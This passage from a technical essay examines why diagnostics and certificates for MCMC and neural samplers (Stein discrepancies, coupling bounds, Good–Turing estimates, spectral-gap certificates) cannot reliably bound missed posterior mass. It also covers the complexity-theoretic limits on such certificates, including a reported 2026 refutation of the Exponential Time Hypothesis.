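is exactly zero, because multiplying this expression by p(x) gives the derivative of f × p, and that integrates to zero. If the average over the sampler's draws is clearly different from zero, the draws don't follow the posterior. A Stein discrepancy is the largest such average over a whole class of functions f. For a suitable class there is a closed formula, a weighted sum over all pairs of draws, which Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies*, set out. This "kernel" version is the one that people mostly use.

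A check based on the slope of the log posterior density at the draws works well for detecting draws that are too spread out or in the wrong place, but badly for detecting missing modes. The slope for a mixture of two modes is an average of their individual slopes, weighted by the probability that a point at x came from each mode. If two equally probable modes are 6 standard deviations apart, a point at the centre of the first came from the second with a probability of about 1.5 × 10^(−8). The second mode therefore changes the slope there by less than 0.0000001. Raising its share of the posterior from 50% to 98% changes the slope by only about 0.000004. If the sampler has draws only around the first mode, the check gives almost the same result whether or not the second mode exists.

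In *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) applied the kernelized Stein discrepancy test to a target with two equal modes. They took all 1,000 draws from the left mode, so the sample missed half the probability. They set the test's false-alarm rate to 5%. Once the modes were about 6 standard deviations apart, the test rejected these samples hardly more than 5% of the time. They also proved that the test has no power, in the limit, if the number of draws grows more slowly than e^(Δ²/64), where Δ is the distance between the modes. At a distance of 40, e^(Δ²/64) is about 7 × 10^10.

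This is consistent with the theorems supporting the method, which show that for suitable kernels, a discrepancy that shrinks to zero implies convergence to the right distribution. Those theorems concern a fixed posterior and an unlimited number of draws.

The kernel Stein discrepancy can also be low when the sampler has found both modes but given them the wrong weights. *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) examines a method that selects 300 of 3,000 draws to make the discrepancy small. The target had 20% of its probability in one mode and 80% in the other, but the selected draws were split about evenly between them.

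Liu and colleagues' repair is to move the draws before the test, using a rule that leaves the true posterior unchanged but can jump between modes. If the sample has the modes in the wrong proportions, the jumps change it and the test detects the change, with almost perfect power in their two-mode example. But the rule needs the modes' locations, which the algorithm estimates first, so the test misses any mode that this step misses. The standard method also needs the slope of the posterior, which doesn't exist when the theories are programs or causal graphs.

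### Coupled chains

Coupling gets much closer to what a certificate needs, because it bounds the total variation distance between the chain's distribution after t steps and the posterior. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of theories. If the chain has no chance of being in some region after t steps, the region's posterior probability can't be larger than the distance, so a proved bound on the distance would also bound m.

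Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, run two chains with the same rules and the same distribution of starting points, but give the first a head start of L steps. From then on, the chains share some of their random numbers. Each still moves correctly on its own, but the two can land on exactly the same theory, and from that moment they stay together. Write τ for the step of the first chain at which they meet. Then

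distance after t steps ≤ average of max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t) / L⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the average runs over all the random choices.

The distance between the sampler's distribution at step t and the posterior is at most the sum of the distances between its distributions at steps t and t + L, t + L and t + 2L, and so on. Each of these distances is at most the probability that the two chains haven't met yet, because the chains agree after they meet. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of L-step intervals after step t before the chains meet.

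For example, with L = 100 and t = 500, every pair that meets by step 600 counts as 0. If 990 of 1,000 pairs do so and the other ten meet at step 750, each of those ten counts as 2, and the estimated bound is 20/1,000 = 0.02.

The inequality holds for the true average, but the analyst has only an estimate from a finite number of pairs. Biswas and colleagues show that this estimate can be too low, using a target with two equal modes, at −4 and 4, and chains started near 10. With a lag of 1, all of the first 1,000 pairs met quickly in the mode at 4, so the estimated bound on the distance fell quickly even though half the posterior lay around the other mode. With 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, one chain in a few of the pairs crossed to the mode at −4 before meeting the other chain. Those pairs took far longer to meet, and the estimated bound rose sharply.

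Averages like this depend on rare, huge values. Suppose one pair in 3,000 takes an extra 100,000 steps to meet. With a lag of 1, such pairs contribute about 33 to the true average, which makes the true bound too large to be informative. Yet a run of 1,000 pairs has a 72% chance of containing no such pair.

A lag of 18,000 solved the problem in their example because it gave the first chain time to cross between the modes before the second one started. The bounds then barely differed between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs of chains. But the analyst has to know roughly how long a crossing takes to choose such a lag. If only one in a billion attempts to cross the barrier around theory D succeeds, the bounds from a lag of 18,000 will look just as reassuring as those from a lag of 1 did.

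Coupling is a very good check for samplers that cross between modes, even if slowly. On a model of a magnet with 32 × 32 sites, Biswas and colleagues used it to compare a sampler that changes one site at a time with parallel tempering, in which chains at different temperatures swap states. They showed that tempering converges much faster. For the strictest tolerances, coupling would be impractical even without hidden modes, because demonstrating a distance of 10^(−8) by averaging over pairs of chains takes well over 10^8 pairs.

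### Unseen theories, and the number of fresh draws

Ecologists have a similar problem. After catching 1,000 butterflies, they want to know the probability that the next one belongs to a new species. Statisticians also call this probability the "missing mass". It equals m if the butterflies correspond to independent draws from the posterior and S corresponds to the set of species caught.

The classic estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, is

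m ≈ (number of theories seen exactly once) / (number of draws).

The formula works because any one draw can be treated as a new draw made after all the others. It would have revealed a theory the others had missed only if none of them matches it, so averaging over all draws gives the fraction that appear exactly once. If 12 theories appear once each in 1,000 draws, the estimated missing mass is 1.2%. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) gives margins of error, and *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) works out how many draws are needed to keep the missing mass below a given tolerance with a given probability.

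The Good–Turing estimate of missing probability assumes independent draws, which a Markov chain doesn't produce. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) describes a "sticky" chain that, at each step, jumps to a random state with a small probability p and otherwise stays where it is. If there are many more states than steps, at least three quarters of the probability is still missing on average when the run ends. But nearly every state the chain visits appears several times in a row, so the Good–Turing estimate, which is the fraction of draws whose state appears only once, averages at most p. With p = 0.01, an analyst would report that about 1% is missing when the true figure is at least 75% on average.

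Their remedy is to leave out a whole window of neighbouring steps when checking whether a draw is new. The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is the number of steps a chain needs to get close to its long-run distribution from any starting point. The average squared error then shrinks roughly in proportion to the mixing time divided by the length of the run. With theory D behind its barrier, the mixing time is longer than any practical run.

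If the analyst can draw independently from the true posterior, an even simpler test can certify a bound on the missed mass. The analyst fixes the explored set S and then takes n new draws. Each falls outside S with probability m, so all n fall inside with probability (1 − m)^n. This drops to 5% at about n = 3/m, because ln 20 is about 3. If 3/m new draws all fall inside S, the analyst can therefore state with 95% confidence that the missed mass is at most m.

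| Purpose | Largest m allowed | Fresh exact draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm of the patch, limit 0.01 | 0.009 | 332 |
| Relative rule, baseline risk 1 in 1,000 | 0.0017 | about 1,800 |
| Relative rule, baseline risk 1 in a million | 1.7 × 10^(−6) | about 1.8 million |
| Plausible set, true theory of 20 bits | 9.5 × 10^(−9) | about 310 million |
| Plausible set, true theory of 50 bits | 8.9 × 10^(−18) | about 3.4 × 10^17 |

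At a billion draws per second, the last row would take about 11 years. Lowering the failure rate from 5% to 1 in 100,000 requires nearly four times as many draws. The test is likely to pass only if the real m is well below the limit. If m is half the limit, all the draws fall inside S only 22% of the time. The test also needs fresh draws, so anyone who finds a draw outside S and adds the new theory to S must start again with new ones.

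For averages, taking this many draws is practical, but they must be exact draws from the posterior. Draws from the sampler under test only show how often that sampler leaves S, so a sampler that can't reach D will pass with any number of draws. If a coupling argument could prove that the sampler's distribution is within ε of the posterior, n draws inside S would show that m is at most 3/n + ε, so ε would have to be below the tolerance too. Exact draws are easy to get for simulated data, and simulation-based calibration uses them to test a sampler, but real data don't come with an exact draw.

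### The largest theory not yet seen

A missing mass of 1% could be a single theory with a posterior of 1%, or a million theories with 10^(−8) each. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) observes that the usual estimates don't distinguish the two cases, and bounds the largest single unseen probability instead.

For cautious bounds on harm, the condition m < δp* ensures that the sampler has found the truth, whose posterior is very probably at least δp*. Since the truth is one theory, it is enough for each missed theory to have a posterior below δp*, even if their total is larger. This is much easier to achieve when the posterior has a long tail of improbable theories, because the total missed probability might never fall to 10^(−8), however long the search.

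Even with exact sampling, finding every theory with a posterior probability of at least q takes many draws when q is small. There are at most 1/q such theories, and n independent draws miss any given one with probability at most e^(−nq). About 2.2 billion exact draws are therefore enough to find every theory above q = 9.5 × 10^(−9) with 95% confidence.

In September 2026, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features*, published a way to get tighter bounds from the same data. Earlier intervals had to hold for the worst possible distribution, and when each draw belongs to one species they depended only on the number of draws. Colombi and colleagues put a prior on the distribution itself, for example one in which the probabilities of successively rarer species fall off as a power law. They then use the fact that for any whole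 number r, the largest unseen probability is at most

(sum of the r-th powers of all unseen probabilities)^(1/r).

The expected value of the sum, given the data, has a simple formula. By Markov's inequality, the sum exceeds this expected value divided by α with probability at most α. The r-th root of that quotient is therefore a bound that fails with probability at most α, and the analyst can pick the r that makes it smallest. With the simplest of the priors for an unlimited number of species and a strength parameter of 10, the expected missing mass after 1,000 draws is about 1%, and the bound on the probability of the largest unseen species is about 0.5% at α = 0.05.

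Colombi and colleagues apply this to an Italian investigation of the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia-type organisation, to judge whether a large undiscovered branch might remain. The police can stop looking once any such branch is probably tiny, and an analyst could stop a posterior sampler by the same rule. Both uses assume that the draws are independent and come from the distribution in question, and that the prior on how quickly probabilities fall off is reasonable. A sample of 1,000 draws from A, B and C would not contradict a prior under which D doesn't exist.

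### When the sampler is a trained network

Replacing the chain with a trained network makes most of these checks easier to pass and less informative. A network that generates each theory from scratch gives independent draws, so even an untrained network has an R-hat close to 1 and an effective sample size close to the number of draws. The Good–Turing estimate becomes valid, but for the network's own distribution rather than the posterior. It correctly predicts how often the network will produce something new, but the network almost never produces theories from a mode it has missed, so the estimate can be small even if that mode has high posterior probability.

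The importance weights don't reveal the missed probability either. Each draw's weight is its prior × likelihood divided by the network's probability of producing it. Suppose the loss measures how much these weights vary across the network's own draws. A perfect network gives every draw the same weight, but so does a network that produces only A, B and C, with probabilities 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08. Apart from rounding, its weights all equal 0.00098, which is Z_S, the sum of prior × likelihood over A, B and C, instead of Z, the sum over all possibilities. The loss is zero in both cases, so further training doesn't change the network.

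Diffusion models and related models have a similar weakness even when their training data cover every mode. They learn the slope of the log density, and *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that the usual loss can't determine the relative weights of disconnected regions. Adding noise to the data merges the regions, and the network may learn the right proportions at those noise levels. But the loss averages over all noise levels, so the problem may persist. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) offers evidence to the contrary. Both papers concern how well a network reproduces proportions present in its training data. Posterior samplers face a harder problem, because nobody has examples from the missing mode to train on.

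An analyst can still train several networks from different random starts and compare them, much as R-hat compares chains. Disagreement between the networks is more informative than agreement, especially if they share an architecture and a source of training examples.

### CerT-MCMC: from a check to a certificate

Hu (2026), in *Self-Certifying Transport MCMC via Dual Spectral-Gap Certificates*, tries to prove that a trained sampler converges. The method, CerT-MCMC, starts with a normalising flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise into parameter values and can compute the probability density of each output. A Markov chain uses these outputs as proposals and applies the usual MCMC acceptance rule, except that it compares importance weights instead of prior × likelihood. Given enough time, this corrects the flow's errors.

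How much time depends on the spectral gap γ, a number between 0 and 1. The remaining error shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − γ per step, so a gap of 0.5 means very fast convergence and a gap of 10^(−9) means practically none. Let C be the difference between the highest and lowest logarithm of the weight anywhere in the region of interest. Hu uses the bound

γ ≥ 2 / (1 + e^C).

A perfect flow has constant weights, so C = 0 and γ = 1. With C = 5, the bound is 0.013. The unknown Z shifts all the log weights equally, so it cancels.

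The constant in this formula makes the lower bound on the gap too high. Suppose the flow proposes one theory 1% of the time and a second 99% of the time, and the first has e² times the weight of the second, so that C = 2. The chain moves from the first to the second with probability 0.134 per step and back with probability 0.01. The gap of a two-state chain is the sum of these, 0.144, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.238. The bound e^(−C) holds, because the gap of such a chain is one divided by the largest ratio of posterior to proposal probability, and that ratio can't exceed e^C. This bound is smaller than Hu's by at most a factor of two, so the gaps below could be too high by up to that factor, but the pattern in them stays the same.

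The remaining task is to bound C from a finite number of points. Hu has two ways of doing it.

The covering certificate spreads points evenly over a region that holds 95% of the flow's probability. It takes the range of log weights at those points and adds a correction for the gaps between them, equal to twice the gap size times the steepest slope of the log weight. With n points in D dimensions, the gap size shrinks only as n^(−1/D). With 200,000 points in 20 dimensions, the gaps are more than half as wide as the region's radius. On a standard banana-shaped test distribution, the certified spectral gap was 0.152 in 2 dimensions, 0.020 in 5, 0.003 in 10 and practically zero in 20. Hu proves that no method that only evaluates points can beat the n^(−1/D) rate in the worst case. The experiments used the steepest slope found at the sampled points, but a valid certificate needs a proved upper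 limit on the slope.

The quantile-core certificate draws from the flow, discards the draws with the highest 1% and lowest 1% of log weights, and takes the range of the remaining log weights as C. Because the log weight is a single number, its quantiles are equally easy to estimate in any dimension. With 200,000 draws, a safety margin of 0.003 on the quantiles' positions is enough for 95% confidence. The certificate gives a spectral gap for a chain confined to the "core", the region where log weights fall within this range, and guarantees that the core holds at least 98% of the flow's probability.

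| Target | Dimensions | Certified gap on the core | Estimated share of the posterior in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 10 | 0.865 | about 98% |
| Banana | 20 | 0.286 | about 95% |
| Sailboat-shaped building | 6 | 0.359 | 97.1% |
| Eight-storey building | 8 | 0.430 | 97.4% |
| Heart disease data | 13 | 0.636 | 98.4% |
| Simulated logistic regression | 20 | 0.026 | 90.1% |

The certificate measures how well a flow fits where it does propose, and it is clearly better at this than older checks. Hu trained three flows on the 10-dimensional banana: one properly, one for only 200 rounds instead of 8,000, and one with too small a network. The chains accepted 98%, 84% and 86% of proposals, respectively. Many analysts would find all three rates satisfactory, but the certified gaps were 0.87, 0.09 and 0.07. On breast cancer data with 30 dimensions, the flow failed outright until Hu rescaled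 the problem. The certificate stayed weak afterwards, with a gap of 0.026 even after discarding 10% of the flow's probability.

Hu also reports that, for the simulated logistic regression, the certificate predicts the effective sample size to within 7% when the outer 20% of the flow's probability is discarded. When only the outer 2% is discarded, as in the table, the prediction is about a fourteenth of the observed value.

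The last column matters most for missed mass, but it contains estimates. The guarantee covers only the flow's probability. Hu estimates the posterior's share by reweighting the same draws from the flow, which works only if those draws include every important region. Hu leaves a rigorous statement about posterior mass to future work.

Suppose the four theories in the patch example are regions that a flow can propose, and the flow gets the proportions of theories A, B and C exactly right but proposes D only once in 10^12 tries. D will almost certainly not appear in 200,000 draws. All the log weights are then equal, so C = 0, the certified gap is 1, and the estimated share of the posterior in the core is 100%. In fact, D holds 2% of the posterior, the true C is about 24, and the gap of the full chain is about 5 × 10^(−11). A few lucky draws of D wouldn't change the certificate either, because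 D would have by far the highest weight and the method discards the highest 1% of weights.

Hu's experiments couldn't have exposed this. The banana-shaped distribution and the logistic regression posteriors each have a single mode. For the heart disease data, Hu trained the flow on 30,000 draws from an ordinary Markov chain, so the training data would also have lacked any mode the chain missed.

*Approximate Spectral Gaps for Markov Chain Mixing Times in High Dimensions* (Atchadé, 2021) shows that if a chain mixes fast when confined to a core region that holds nearly all of the posterior, then the unconfined chain also gets close to the whole posterior quickly from a good starting distribution. Even with the best possible start, proving with this theorem that the chain gets every probability right to within 0.01 requires the posterior mass outside the region to be below about 6 × 10^(−6).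 The analyst would have to supply that bound on the missed mass before using the theorem.

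## Why samples alone cannot prove that nothing was missed

The checks that came closest to bounding m all relied on something besides the sampler's output, such as a proved limit on a slope or exact draws from the posterior. Even a cleverer diagnostic would need such additional information. A short argument shows that no useful certificate is possible when the analyst can only look up the products of individual theories. When the analyst can also read the formula behind the products, the known limits depend on unproved conjectures and don't rule out every certificate.

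### A spike where nobody looked

Suppose a sampler has found a set S of causal graphs, and N other graphs remain. The analyst can compute the product prior × likelihood for any graph but knows nothing else about these products. The products for the graphs in S add up to Z_S. In one case, the remaining graphs all have products of practically zero, so the missed posterior probability m is practically zero too. In another, the same is true except that one graph, at a random position among them, has a product equal to Z_S, so m is one half. The analyst can distinguish the two cases only by computing the product for that graph.

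With k queries, the chance of finding the spike is at most k/N. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because until the spike is found, the answers don't indicate where it is. For ten variables, N is about 4.2 × 10^18, so a computer that scores a billion graphs per second for a year has a 0.75% chance of finding the spike. For twenty variables, the chance is about 10^(−56).

Suppose a certification method is wrong at most 1% of the time, whatever the posterior. Let q be the probability that it certifies "m is below 0.009" when there is no spike. If there is a spike, the method behaves exactly the same unless it finds the spike, so it issues a false certificate with probability at least q − k/N. That probability can be at most 0.01, so q is at most 0.01 + k/N. With ten variables and a year of computing, even if the search had missed nothing, the method would certify it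 less than 2% of the time.

A likelihood can't exceed 1, so the product of a theory's prior and likelihood can't exceed its prior. This bound rules out a large spike only when Z_S is large, which is rare with a lot of data. For example, a theory that gives each of 1,000 yes-or-no records a probability of 0.5 has a likelihood of about 10^(−301). A theory that gives each record a probability of 0.6 has a likelihood about 10^79 times as large, which makes up for a very small prior.

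When theories contain adjustable numbers, neighbouring theories usually have similar products, so each query also gives some information about nearby theories. The proof of Hu's n^(−1/D) limit shows how little this helps in many dimensions. Suppose the log weight has a slope of at most L inside a ball of radius R in D dimensions, and the analyst queries n points. Comparing volumes shows that some point in the ball is at least about R × n^(−1/D) away from all of them. A flat function and one that is flat except for a cone of slope L around that point agree at every queried point. Any bound valid for both must allow for the cone's height, about L × R × n^(−1/D). Halving this allowance takes four times as many points in two dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty.

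Hu notes that this limit applies to the highest weight anywhere in the region and doesn't rule out certificates based on how much probability lies at each weight. But a narrow bump can also hold most of the probability if its sides are steep enough. If the log posterior density is 20 nats higher on one hundred-millionth of the volume and flat elsewhere, that small part holds 83% of the posterior, and 200,000 random points all miss it with probability 99.8%.

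### Found theories support only half of the claim

Adding up the products of the theories found gives Z_S, a lower bound on Z that anyone can check. The missed posterior probability is m = 1 − Z_S/Z, so an upper bound on m requires an upper bound on Z, which must also cover the theories that were not found. More sampling can raise Z_S but can't turn it into an upper bound.

In complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, the two sides of this asymmetry are called NP and coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether any assignment of values to the n true-or-false variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. An assignment that works proves that the answer is "yes". Whether the formula is unsatisfiable is a coNP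 question. One working assignment proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a kind of short proof that can always confirm a "yes".

Bounding m can be just as hard. Suppose each of the 2^n assignments to a formula with n variables is a theory, and the sampler has found only one additional default theory. The default theory and every satisfying assignment have the same product, and every other assignment has a product 4^n times smaller. Then m is at least one half if the formula is satisfiable and below 2^(−n) if it is not. A certificate that m is below one half would therefore prove the formula unsatisfiable.

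The analyst can read the formula here, so the hidden-spike argument doesn't apply. But if every true claim that nothing was missed had a short certificate that was quick to check, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists don't believe. So some posteriors may have no short certificate to find, however long the analyst searches.

Sampling is also hard in the worst case. *An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods* (Alonzo Matamoros, 2020) reports two results by Tosh and Dasgupta. The first is that finding the single most probable theory is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The second is that no polynomial-time method can solve the general approximate-sampling problem unless NP equals RP. A polynomial-time method is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's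 size, and RP is the class of problems that randomised programs can solve in polynomial time with errors in one direction only.

### Testing convergence with the program in hand

Most convergence checks look only at a chain's output, but a tester could also study the program that generates it. Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, ask how much this would help. They give the tester the complete rule for the chain's next move and a number of steps, t. In two of their three versions, the tester also gets a correct upper bound, t_max, on the mixing time from any starting state, and may use computation polynomial in t and t_max.

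The test should pass the chain if the chain's distribution after t steps is clearly within a distance of 1/4 of its long-run distribution, and fail it if the distance is still clearly above 1/4 after several times as many steps. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

| What the test covers | Limit on the mixing time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One given starting point | Known | SZK-hard |
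| Every starting point | Known | coNP-hard |
| Every starting point | None | PSPACE-complete |

SZK, short for "statistical zero knowledge", is a class of questions whose answers a powerful prover can demonstrate without revealing anything else. A typical one is whether two programs that turn random bits into outputs have output distributions that are nearly the same or far apart. Testing convergence is "SZK-hard", meaning that a fast test would make it possible to answer all such questions quickly, which researchers believe is impossible.

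To prove this, Bhatnagar and colleagues build a chain that carries an output and a counter from 1 to M. At each step, the chain replaces the output with a fresh one from the first program if the counter shows 1, and from the second program if it shows 2. Otherwise it keeps the old output. It then resets the counter at random. If the counter starts at 1, the distance from the long-run distribution after t steps is

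½ × ((M − 2)/M)^(t − 1) × (distance between the two programs).

When M = 1,000 and the two programs are identical, the chain converges after one step. If the programs never produce the same output, the distance is still 0.41 after 100 steps. A test that can distinguish these cases can also determine whether the programs agree.

The proof for arbitrary starting points uses SAT. The chain walks among the assignments of a formula by flipping one variable at a time, but when it reaches a satisfying assignment it stays there for a very long time. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the chain mixes from any starting point in roughly n × log n steps. If it is satisfiable, a chain that starts at a satisfying assignment takes far longer. Confirming that the chain mixes quickly from every starting point therefore amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable.

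However, the assignment that traps the chain needn't have much probability. With 100 variables and a chain that leaves it about once in a million steps, that assignment has a long-run probability of about 4 × 10^(−25). Missing it wouldn't matter for an average, or even for a tolerance of 10^(−8). This theorem is therefore more relevant to convergence tests than to m, and the example with the default theory is more relevant to certificates.

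PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in that class. In this proof, the chain's states are the possible memory contents of a computer. If the computation accepts, strong links connect all the states. Otherwise, only one very weak link leads to the accepting state, and the chain takes much longer to mix. Bhatnagar and colleagues consider this version mainly of theoretical interest.

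These results cover every possible diagnostic, including those not yet invented. But someone who knew t_max wouldn't need a diagnostic, because running the chain for longer would be enough. The distance shrinks at least fourfold every t_max steps, so 14 × t_max steps bring it below 10^(−8). A proven upper bound on the mixing time is therefore valuable if running the chain for that long is practical.

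### One peak, and a chain that never gets there

A chain can also miss nearly all of the posterior when there is no second mode. *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors* (Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which theories are points on a sphere in n dimensions, with a uniform prior. The log-likelihood is 1.05 × n × x³, where x is the cosine of the angle between a theory and the truth. The fit improves steadily as a theory moves towards the truth, so the chain doesn't have to pass through worse-fitting theories to get there.

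The obstacle is volume, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near x = 0, and the share near a given x falls off roughly as (1 − x²)^(n/2). With n = 1,000, multiplying this share by the likelihood gives the region around x = 0.76 about 10^13 times as much posterior probability as the region around x = 0. But a chain with small steps has to cross the region around x = 0.37 to get from one to the other, and that region has only about a billionth as much probability as the region around x = 0.

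A random point from the prior typically has an x of about 0.03, so almost every chain starts on the wrong side. A chain would need about a billion steps to reach even the middle of the gap. Until then, several chains could agree closely with one another while m was almost 1.

Bandeira and colleagues prove similar results for a class of regression problems with common priors. The time a sampler needs to reach the bulk of the posterior grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, for both random-walk and gradient-based samplers. The theorems assume a bad starting point and small steps.

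Other methods also seem to have trouble in a noisy version of the sphere problem. The posterior concentrates around the truth once the signal exceeds a fixed strength, but researchers conjecture that every polynomial-time algorithm fails unless the signal grows at least as fast as a certain power of n.

### Proving an upper bound with a secret sample

So far the analyst has worked alone. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover without having to trust it. The prover could be a large search program run by the company that wants its patch approved.

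Proving that a set is large doesn't require any secrets. Bhatnagar and colleagues use a variant of the Goldwasser–Sipser protocol. In the original protocol, the verifier picks a random hash function, which sorts all candidates into buckets. With 1,000 buckets, a set of a million members has about 1,000 members in any one bucket. The verifier names a bucket, asks the prover for its members and checks each one. If the set has only half a million members, the prover can produce only about 500.

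This doesn't work for proving that a set is small, because the prover can leave members out. Such a proof becomes possible if the verifier holds a uniformly random member of the set and the prover doesn't know which one. Suppose the prover claims that the set has at most K members. The verifier picks a hash function with 10K buckets, reveals which bucket the secret member falls into, and asks the prover to name the member.

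If the claim is true, the secret member is alone in its bucket at least 90% of the time, so the prover can find it. If the set has more than 100K members, the prover succeeds less than 10% of the time, because it can give only one answer per bucket and so at most 10K members can lead to a correct reply. Repeating the test with fresh secret members makes the result more reliable. Asking for 49 secret members at once can distinguish a set of size K from one that is only 10% larger, because 1.1^49 is above 100.

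The same method can bound Z. In the patch example, each theory gets one ticket for every 0.00001 of its product, so A has 60 tickets, B has 30, C has 8 and D has 2. The total of 100 tickets corresponds to Z. Drawing a random ticket is equivalent to drawing an exact posterior sample and then picking one of that theory's tickets at random, so a verifier with secret exact samples can check an upper bound on Z. A prover that has not found D fails whenever the secret ticket belongs to D.

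If the verifier draws the secret ticket from a sampler that never reaches D, the protocol bounds only the 98 tickets of A, B and C. A prover that claims a total of 98 then passes at least 90% of the time, just as it would if the claim were true. If the prover learns the secret ticket, it can name that ticket no matter how many others there are. The simpler test with 3/m exact draws works when the verifier can check whether a draw belongs to S. The interactive version also works for sets that are much too large to list.

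Bhatnagar and colleagues use similar ideas for convergence from a given start. To check a claim that the chain has not converged, the verifier secretly flips a coin, runs the chain for either t steps or much longer, and shows the prover the final state. The prover has to say which run it came from. If the two distributions are a distance d apart, the prover can be right at most (1 + d)/2 of the time. (The paper gives 1/2 + d, which would exceed 1 for distant distributions.)

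The prover shows that the chain has converged by demonstrating that the two distributions overlap almost completely. This claim puts a lower bound on the size of the overlap, so the prover can support it with examples. The method works because the known upper bound on the mixing time lets the verifier produce nearly exact samples for comparison.

### Counting with a SAT solver

A program that can decide satisfiability can also provide upper bounds. An NP oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any SAT question in one step. To estimate how many assignments satisfy a formula, a program adds random parity conditions, such as "an even number of these variables are true", and uses the oracle after each one to check whether any solutions are left. Each condition removes about half of the remaining solutions, so about a million solutions would run out after about 20 conditions.

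This gives the count to within a constant factor. Counting the joint solutions of many separate copies of the formula makes the estimate more precise. With 140 copies, an error of a factor of 4 in the joint count becomes an error of only about 1% in the original count. A randomised program with an NP oracle can therefore approximate the count to any reasonable accuracy in polynomial time. The oracle's answer that no solutions are left is crucial because it covers every candidate, and samples can't provide it.

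With the tickets, this becomes a method for posteriors, provided that a formula can describe the theories and their products. The program can also count only the tickets outside S. A factor-of-two error in that count then hardly matters, even if m has to be below 10^(−8), whereas subtracting Z_S from an estimate of Z would require the estimate to be accurate to at least eight digits.

Real solvers can take exponential time, but Dell and Lapinskas (2017) show in *Fine-grained reductions* that approximately counting solutions needn't be much slower than deciding whether one exists. Their result concerns k-SAT, where each condition in the formula mentions at most k variables. If, for some constant c between 1 and 2, k-SAT with n variables can be decided in about c^n steps for every k, then the number of solutions can be approximated in (c + o(1))^n steps, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n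 grows.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. Dell and Lapinskas proved that ETH holds if and only if no algorithm can approximate the number of solutions to within a factor of 1 + ε in 2^(o(n))/ε² steps, where o(n) means anything that grows more slowly than n.

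OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October, with proofs that a computer has checked. An internal Claude model found the main algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) without human input. A blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), explains that OpenAI's algorithm handles k-SAT for every fixed k. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes

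2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))) steps,

where O hides a constant factor. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted an elementary proof of the refutation, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

Both algorithms count solutions exactly without visiting every assignment. This matters for missed mass because an exact count is also an upper bound. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or 2 is on" and "switch 2 or 3 is on". Five settings obey both rules. The method uses a dial T to gradually replace switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3, and the count becomes 5 − 2T.

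At T = 1 the rules no longer share a switch, so the problem splits into two small counts, 3 and 1, whose product is 3. The slope there is −2, so extending the line back to T = 0 gives the correct count of 5. In large problems the line becomes a more complicated curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from several values of T. This requires access to the rules themselves.

The new algorithms make no practical difference yet. Dias and Lima calculated that even if the hidden constant were just 2, OpenAI's general bound would beat checking every assignment only above about 10^32 variables. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, they worked out the constants in the proof and found that it guarantees no speed-up until the number of variables and conditions, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

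Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, finds that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that no algorithm of Anthropic's type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

The refutation doesn't affect the hidden-spike argument, which assumes nothing about the speed of computers. The convergence-testing theorems don't depend on ETH either. They show that a fast test would solve other problems that seem hard. P versus NP, the question of whether every NP problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

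Researchers have to weaken their estimates of how slow the worst cases must be. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends returning to a 1990 conjecture, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture. Under it, no general method can decide in 2^(n^0.99) steps whether m is tiny or at least one half in the example with the default theory. The paper also shows that many other lower bounds, including bounds for counting, still hold with slightly smaller exponents.

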